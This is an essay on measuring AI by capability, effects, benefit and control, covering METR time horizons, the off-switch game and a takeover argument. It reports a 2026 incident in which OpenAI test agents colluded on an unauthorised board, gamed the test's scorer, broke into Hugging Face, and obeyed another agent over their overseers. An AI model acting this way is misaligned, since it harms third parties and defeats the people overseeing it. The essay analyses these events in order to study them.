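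Aerodynamic theory then let engineers predict how a wing would behave before it carried passengers. Hayes and Ford expected computer science to do the same for AI, but so far it hasn't. No theory predicts which easy questions a model will get wrong, so researchers have to test the model to find out. Aviation also had inspectors. From 1926 the United States required commercial aircraft to have a certificate of airworthiness, and officials could refuse one without deciding whether aircraft fly the way birds do.

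Engineers using theory and inspection still missed some dangers. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within a few months of each other. British investigators put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal tore. Repeated pressure had made cracks grow from the corners of openings in the cabin. Studying birds would not have revealed this danger, because birds don't suffer from metal fatigue. The investigators found it because they knew how the aircraft flew and what flying did to its metal skin. De Havilland built the next Comets with thicker metal and rounder windows.

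## Can AI be described by what it does instead of by how intelligent it is?

Several people have proposed describing what an AI system does instead of asking how intelligent it is, just as inspectors can approve an aircraft without a definition of flight. But "what it does" could mean the problems it solves in a test, the jobs it finishes in an office or the changes it brings about in the world, and a system can do very well by one of these measures and poorly by another.

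### Transformative AI and capable AI

In 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority and needed to specify which AI it meant. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined "transformative AI" as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Its examples included AI that outperforms people in many kinds of jobs, AI that makes major contributions to science or engineering, and AI surveillance or weapons that become the main cause of such a transition. A system could therefore be transformative without being general, and without anyone agreeing that it was intelligent.

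Readers tended to miss how high a bar this is. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Business writers probably added to the confusion by announcing a "fourth industrial revolution" with each new wave of gadgets. The smartphone changed daily life a great deal, but not on the scale of moving most of a country's workers off the land.

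The definition helps in deciding what to prepare for, but it is hard to use as a measure. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and someone in 1790 could only have guessed whether steam was transformative. The historian Arnold Toynbee did not popularise the phrase "industrial revolution" in English until the 1880s.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing AI by an effect that people could check within months. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) suggested giving an AI system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform. The system would have to research the market, design a product, find a manufacturer and sell the goods. Suleyman wrote that the aim was to find out whether the machine could have a meaningful impact in the world, not "whether the machine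 is intelligent as such". He calls what the test detects artificial capable intelligence, which an article quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* describes as programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention. According to Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, he was still recommending the test in January 2026, with the condition that the AI make the money legally.

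A system that passed would clearly be able to do a lot, but profit is a poor measure of how much, because it also depends on luck, buyers and competition. Suppose one online shop in a hundred grows tenfold through luck alone. A company that gave the instruction to a hundred copies of a mediocre system could expect one to pass. If thousands of excellent systems entered the same market, they would undercut one another and most would fail, though none had become less able.

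### Capability and power

In April 2025, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in *AI as Normal Technology* splitting what people call intelligence into capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think power is what matters when people worry about superintelligence, and that arguing about intelligence distracts from it. They call the notion of superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" (quoted in Stephens, *AI as Normal Technology*).

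Prehistoric people had brains much like ours. People today can cross oceans, cure infections and warm the planet because earlier generations built up knowledge, tools and institutions, rather than because their brains are better. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that technology has always been the main source of human power, and that people who use AI will gain power from it as they did from earlier tools.

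Narayanan and Kapoor restate the fear of superintelligence without using that word: AI systems will become more and more capable, their capability will give them more and more power, and eventually people will lose control of them. They accept that capability will keep growing, but think people should limit the power that capable systems get. A program may be a better trader than anyone at a bank, but it has no power over the bank's money until somebody gives it an account. The bank can cap the account, require a signature for large trades and keep a log. People who expect superintelligence usually doubt that such limits would hold, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals.

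The other half of the essay is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building products and from diffusion, the slow process by which people adopt the products and reorganise their work. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses language models as an example of invention, an AI code editor as an example of a product, and individuals creating simple apps as an example of early adoption. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. AI could be normal in this sense and also transformative in Karnofsky's, since the industrial revolution took generations.

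The comparison with prehistoric people can't show how much brains matter, because they had much the same brains as we do. Similarly, if every pupil in a class has the same textbook, the textbook can't explain why some get better marks, but it may still be the reason any of them can do algebra. A comparison with chimpanzees, who have hands and live in groups but never built a steam engine, suggests that brains matter a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still argue that people with human brains, good tools and AI will be hard to overpower.

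*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, agrees with much of the essay on benchmarks and slow diffusion but denies that AI is merely another tool. A hammer gives power only to the person using it, whereas an AI agent can use tools itself. If human power comes from bank accounts, software and organisations, an agent that can use all three has the same sources of power as a person. The distinction between capability and power is still useful because it directs attention to what an agent can access. But sufficiently capable systems may gain access that nobody meant to give them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

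Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to far surpass people, as it has in chess, on relatively few real-world mental tasks. Mathematics now looks like one of those tasks. But a proof gives a machine no power over anything, so progress in mathematics does little to weaken their distinction.

Other readers accept most of the argument but not its emphasis. A response published by O'Reilly also says adoption is slow, but adds that AI lets people do things faster and in greater volume than they ever could before, so harm can grow too. A sympathetic article in Prospect points out that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training them. Its author still worries about the word "normal". A participant in the discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* shared that worry.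 He or she had taken the word to mean things like smartphones and autocorrect, but found that Narayanan was imagining AI that might eventually run a company.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the word and the thesis. In September 2025 they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to correct misreadings of the essay. They found it strange that interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because they had never argued that models would stop improving. According to the same discussion, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Companies now sell such assistants, but his condition is less decisive than it sounds, because whether they work out of the box depends on how many errors a buyer will tolerate.

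### How METR measures a time horizon

Separating capability from power requires a way to measure capability. The best-known measure for AI agents comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

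METR first measures how long each task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.

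It then runs the model six times on each task, checks for runs in which the model cheated, and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the probability p that the model completes a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and k is 1. It should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

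The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task would take a person, though people often take them to mean how long an AI can work without help. When the AI succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. It also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR wants tasks that can't be split up in this way, such as fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault.

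Horizons have grown from two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from one hour to 27 takes slightly less than five doublings, or about seventeen months. About twenty months passed between METR's first report, in March 2025, and this one, which is reasonably close given that METR had changed the tasks.

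### Noise, and tasks without checkable answers

METR acknowledges that these numbers are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate with a likely range of 5 to 66 hours, which METR called extremely noisy. The range was so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. To locate the 50% point, it needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, but the best models were completing nearly every task in the set. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so it added longer ones.

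Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the change also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth from one model to the next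 would look the same. The trend could still be wrong if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check. So METR's measure is better at showing how fast models improve than at showing exactly what one model can do, which is what legislators need to know if they want a fixed capability threshold.

The time a task takes a person is also an odd measure of its difficulty. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR hopes that human time can serve as a common unit for almost any model on almost any task. But a person may need half an hour to multiply two twenty-digit numbers by hand, while a cheap computer does it instantly. By this measure, the computer has a long horizon in arithmetic but none in cooking. METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work, so the 27-hour figure applies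 to software and related fields, not to mental work in general.

Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success and works best when success is easy to check. Epoch AI therefore warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

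METR's November update included some creative tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year earlier, their test designs had been "clearly below the bar", but METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Kapoor welcomed these tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

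### From tests to finished work

A model with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work at an office. METR gives its testers little background, so its times are closer to a new employee's than to those of somebody who knows the project. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. METR's original paper lists sixteen kinds of mess, such as mistakes that can't be undone and success that is hard to recognise. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model in that paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

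OpenAI has since measured how often its agents succeed at research tasks that its own staff gave them (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This is fast progress, but it is far from 27 hours. The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

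The difference is larger when agents must be reliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this difference arises because tasks are measured by how long people take, and a specialist may finish up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times too long. Those estimates are also extrapolated from a general index of capability, not measured directly, so the exact multiples are less certain than the conclusion that the tests are easier than real work.

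Even when an AI does the job, the effect on what people finally get may be small. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before the tools were so common. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects programmers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by 30%.

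Demirer and colleagues explain this by the stages that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The simplest case has one AI stage and one human stage with equal weight. If x is the output of the AI stage and the human stage stays at 1, final output is:

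(½x^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Output is 1 when x is 1. Raising x to 2.8, a 180% increase, raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited x would raise it by 26%, and any gain beyond that has to come from the human stage. This model is simpler than the one Demirer and colleagues use, which has several stages, but it shows how a very large gain in capability can have a modest effect.

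More releases didn't mean more use, either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Releases of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly.

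Both figures are useful, since the 180% measures the effect on programmers and the 30% measures the effect on software. A manager deciding how many programmers to hire needs both, along with some idea of whether AI will take over reviewing next. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a substance that will dissolve human institutions. In this study, human institutions seem to have kept most of the programmers' gain from reaching the software.

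### Forecasts of effects

People can confirm an effect only after it has happened, so preparing for one requires forecasts. Those forecasts still depend heavily on how the question is worded, even though asking about effects instead of intelligence was meant to make the questions clearer.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their answers gave an even chance by 2116. Neither question mentioned intelligence, and AI Impacts asked both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The two dates are almost 70 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks,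 so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

The researchers may have pictured a list of separate problems when asked about "every task", and people such as nurses or head teachers, whose work is hard to list, when asked about "every occupation". Respondents who got the second question had also just considered particular occupations, including one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Whatever the reason, quoting only one of the dates would have given a misleading impression of what researchers thought.

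Both dates are now mainly of historical interest. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates much earlier after METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. It also reports that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from METR's study, and that others strongly dispute many of the premises behind such forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people act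 to slow down.

These forecasters follow AI unusually closely and don't represent researchers in general. They are also forecasting different events from those in the survey. Mowshowitz complains that people who discuss "timelines" often mean different milestones, and he distinguishes AI that can automate AI research from AI that can do every task on a computer. Neither milestone requires physical work, such as fitting a boiler, so a forecaster could expect both within two years and still think that a machine able to do every occupation is much further away.

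## What would it mean to aim at benefit and control instead?

Time horizons show what AI can do, and software releases show how much of that work gets finished, but a system can do well on both while doing things people don't want. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook with the joke about pigeons, thinks this problem starts with the field's definition of intelligence.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces that definition back to Aristotle. People are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied the same standard to machines. They give a machine an objective, such as winning at chess or getting the most clicks, and it counts as more intelligent the more reliably it achieves that objective. Russell calls this way of building AI "a mistake" and wants machines whose actions we can expect to achieve *our* objectives. BBC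 Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* calls such machines beneficial and says they are "probably what we should have aimed for all along".

Under the new definition, the machine still chooses actions by their expected results, so it needs just as much skill at planning, predicting and learning. In chess, where people can state the objective completely, the two definitions give the same result, and Russell treats the old one as a special case of the new. They differ when the stated objective leaves something out. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes social media software that selects posts to maximise clicks. Russell argues that it learns to make its users more predictable, which may contribute to political extremism. The evidence about politics is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the selected posts with chronological ones for three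 months around the 2020 US election, and users' political attitudes hardly changed. But whatever its effect on politics, software that gets millions of clicks people later regret is intelligent by the old definition and not beneficial by the new one.

The biggest change is that nobody can tell whether a machine is beneficial by examining only the machine. A route planner that always finds the fastest road suits a courier, but not a learner driver who is afraid of motorways. Since the objectives are in people's heads, Russell wants the machine to start out uncertain about them and learn from what people say and do. He admits this is difficult. A machine that watched a chess player blunder might conclude that she wanted to lose. People's aims also conflict and change over time, and changing what people want might be easier for a machine than providing it.

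"Beneficial" can't simply replace "intelligent", because it doesn't measure ability. A smoke alarm, for example, does what its owner wants but can do very little. José Hernández-Orallo, who devised the C-Test, argued in a 2017 post on Cambridge University Press's blog that a system needs intelligence to foresee the consequences of its actions, stay within the law and learn what people value. In the short term, he was more worried about "supersilly robots" than superintelligent ones.

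### The off-switch game

Russell claims that uncertainty about people's objectives makes a machine easier to control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he wrote with three colleagues, supports this with a simple mathematical model of a robot whose only aim is to do what is good for a particular person. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether she would want it. It can act immediately, without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

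Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows what the action is worth, she will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to be obedient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for someone who always decides correctly, and that it gains by waiting unless it is certain whether the action is good or bad.

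But people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p, which simplifies to 6 − 10p. This falls to 2 when p is 0.4, and if she errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing her. When p is 0.5, her choice is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a person to lightning, which can also stop a robot but gives it no information about whether its plan was good. They think it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking the child to preschool.

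The threshold is 0.4 because that is how often the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, waiting is better only if the person errs less often than the robot. If the robot were right 95% of the time, the person would have to err less than 5% of the time. So control in this game depends on how people's judgement compares with the machine's. This is still a comparison of ability, but a much narrower one than a comparison of general intelligence. For example, a car may brake better than any driver and still be worse than its passenger at judging whether she wants to stop for lunch.

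The robot also needs to know how reliable its own judgement is. Suppose it believes the action is good with probability 0.99, when the true figure is 0.6, and the person errs 5% of the time. It calculates that acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it acts without waiting for her. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5. Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an underconfident robot is ineffective, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

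*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves in a related model that the best-performing robot obeys every order only if the person giving the orders is rational. This is a reason to allow some disobedience, but only if the robot's estimates are good. Someone who can't check those estimates has a good reason to keep a working off switch, even if she knows she makes mistakes.

A person and a machine can also know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a woman who asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

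| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person and a machine with the same aims can benefit when the machine sometimes acts without asking her.

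In this example the assistant could tell her which code it has. She would then run only the combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always leave the decision to a rational person who knows everything it knows, but that if the machine knows everything the person knows, it never needs to ask. Between those extremes, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can sometimes make the best machine defer less. This matters for agents that take thousands of steps, because they can't pass on everything they have learned in a form anyone has time to read.

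All these results depend on the machine trying to do what is good for the person. If training has given it some other aim, being unsure of her wishes gives it no reason to wait for her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the machine can learn about her wishes only from that decision. A machine with another source of information might disable the switch, learn about her wishes from that source, and then decide whether to act.

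Developers train today's language models rather than building them as players of this game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make deference a stable habit. But the habit might not hold in situations unlike those in training.

### Control of what, and by whom?

An off switch is only part of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control of AI seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Winning the lottery doesn't count, because nobody can do it reliably. Making the sun rise doesn't count either, because it will rise anyway.

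They say control has four requirements, which heating a house can illustrate. The owner has to be able to choose a temperature and change her mind. The thermostat has to read the temperature, decide whether the house is too cold and turn on the boiler. The boiler has to be powerful enough for the coldest night of the year. And the rest of the family has to want roughly the same temperature, or someone will keep letting the heat out by opening the windows. Only the boiler requirement is much like a comparison of ability, since it compares what the system can do with whatever gets in its way.

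This definition is about whether people get what they want, which is different from whether they control a machine or can stop it. A bank can unplug a trading program that is losing money, but that won't make the program trade well. People can also lose the practical ability to stop a system even if the switch still works. For example, a hospital that laid off the staff who read its scans after buying a diagnostic program can't turn the program off without leaving patients undiagnosed.

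The operator may also have complete control while everyone else loses their say. If a government had a perfectly obedient surveillance system, citizens might find it much harder to organise against the government. An off switch in the government's hands wouldn't help them. They would need courts, elections or a free press that could still change what the system was for.

According to Chin and colleagues, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Their examples include courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI and journals swamped with fake papers. The programs that produced these may have done exactly what their users asked. This kind of loss doesn't require superintelligence, or even an especially capable system, since many mediocre forgeries could overwhelm a court.

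The definition is so broad that a farmer loses control when it doesn't rain, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that such losses are nothing new. The definition doesn't help an engineer much in deciding whether a particular system is safe to run. It is more useful for working out who has lost control, and over what. If a company's agents delete its customers' records by mistake, the customers have lost control of their data, but the company may still be able to stop the agents and restore a backup.

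### Limiting what a system is for

If machines are harder to control when they can do more than people can check, developers could build machines that do less. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead. An engineer testing a car's brakes knows what speeds, loads and road surfaces they have to cope with and what counts as failure. She couldn't specify the conditions or the failures for a system meant to do anything. Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement, but their argument about testing doesn't depend on that history.

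Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety engineering, suggested in 2023 how developers might supply the missing definition. She proposed assessing AI systems in general with an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. For a self-driving taxi, these might include certain streets, a maximum speed and no snow. Engineers can list what could go wrong under those conditions, test for it, and make the taxi pull over if it starts to snow.

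Her approach partly answers Gebru and Torres, because people can define the scope of a use even if the model itself has no defined scope. A hospital could test a general language model on summarising discharge letters without anyone certifying it for law or chemistry. But the model would still have its other abilities, and the hospital would have to make sure that nothing in a letter triggered them.

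The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality and high intelligence, by which he means competence at mental tasks. He wants developers to avoid systems that have all three, and worries less about generality alone. A program that predicts protein structures is competent but narrow, and it does nothing until somebody uses it. A self-driving car is autonomous, but only on roads. A chatbot may be general and competent, but if it can only answer, a person still has to act on the answer.

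This allows a lot of useful AI, including general systems that Gebru and Torres would reject. But autonomy is hard to withhold, because a programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it decide what to do next. Companies have a strong reason to do this, since many customers would rather have the work done than get advice about it. Somebody also has to decide how much competence is too much, as with any rule that limits how far AI may exceed people.

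The best argument against limiting generality is that general systems are useful because nobody has to decide their uses in advance. The makers of early personal computers couldn't have listed everything people would do with them. A collection of specialised programs could cover many of the same uses, but someone would have to foresee each use and pay for a program to serve it, and perhaps nobody would ever do that for a disease with two hundred patients.

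Russell agrees about the benefits, even though control is his main concern. He thinks general-purpose AI would be worth far more than a collection of narrow systems, because it could take on whole projects that now require many kinds of specialist. He imagines, for example, raising everyone on Earth to a living standard that would be respectable in a rich country. This would take almost a tenfold increase in world output, and he puts its present value at $13.5 quadrillion. He is estimating the value of reaching that goal, not the likelihood that AI will reach it. Because the potential benefits are so large, an argument for narrow systems has to count the benefits people would give up as well as the accidents they would avoid.

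### What mattered after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

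According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's systems.

Hugging Face dealt with the attack before it knew which model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and other credentials, and reported the attack to law enforcement. To do this, they had to find out which systems the agents had reached and what data they had seen, but not whether the agents were intelligent.

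To prevent another attack, OpenAI also needed to know why this one had happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to both the models' behaviour and the company's safeguards. An internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

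In Chin and colleagues' terms, part of OpenAI's control loop was missing, and the part that worked didn't lead to effective action. The agents' goals had also moved away from the company's. During training, some models had been rewarded for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. The test then gave them problems they may have had no legitimate way to solve. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

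The off-switch game helps explain what was missing. The agents could have stopped or asked for help, but they rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its instructions, but carried on when another agent told it to. It deferred to that agent instead of a person with the authority to decide. OpenAI now says it is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken.

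Ability alone doesn't explain the behaviour. Some agents read the message board and refused to join in, although most of the activity came from a single model. In a later test, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, and the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. An intelligence score couldn't have predicted that difference, because the model was the same in both conditions.

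Capability still mattered a lot. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat might have got no further than a failed login. OpenAI now requires its monitors to run whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, and it has stricter rules for its more advanced Astra models. OpenAI could write these rules without defining intelligence because they compare one model with another, though someone who accepts Legg and Hutter's definition could fairly say that the rules are still about intelligence. OpenAI must also decide how to treat a new model that is better than Sol at some things and worse at others.

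The break-in gives some support to both sides of the argument about generality. In favour of Gebru and Torres, each agent had a narrow assignment, but the model's abilities went well beyond it, so limiting the assignment didn't limit what the system could do. On the other side, a specialised hacking program could also be dangerous, and a general model helped Hugging Face defend itself. The company used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers.

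Officials have mostly asked about OpenAI's conduct. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of fifteen states demanded transparency and accountability and alleged inadequate safeguards and oversight. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to ask which "motives" lead agents to misbehave and how training and deployment produce them. Researchers can study which rewards strengthened a behaviour without deciding whether the agent has a mind, though the word "motives" suggests one.

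California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

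International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not necessarily successful attacks. No court has ruled on the claims. A judge may have to consider what the agents could do, what OpenAI knew about them and what precautions it took, but neither claim depends on whether the agents were intelligent.

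## Do arguments that AI is dangerous depend on a definition of intelligence?

California's lawsuit is about something that has already happened. The best-known arguments that AI could be disastrous for humanity are about systems nobody has built yet, and they use the word "intelligence" at almost every step:

1. People have power over other animals because people are more *intelligent*.
2. People may build machines much more *intelligent* than themselves.
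3. Almost any level of *intelligence* can go with almost any final goal, so the machines' goals need not be ours.
4. A sufficiently *intelligent* machine will work out that staying switched on and gathering resources would help with almost any goal.
5. Machines could therefore take power from people and use it for something people don't want.

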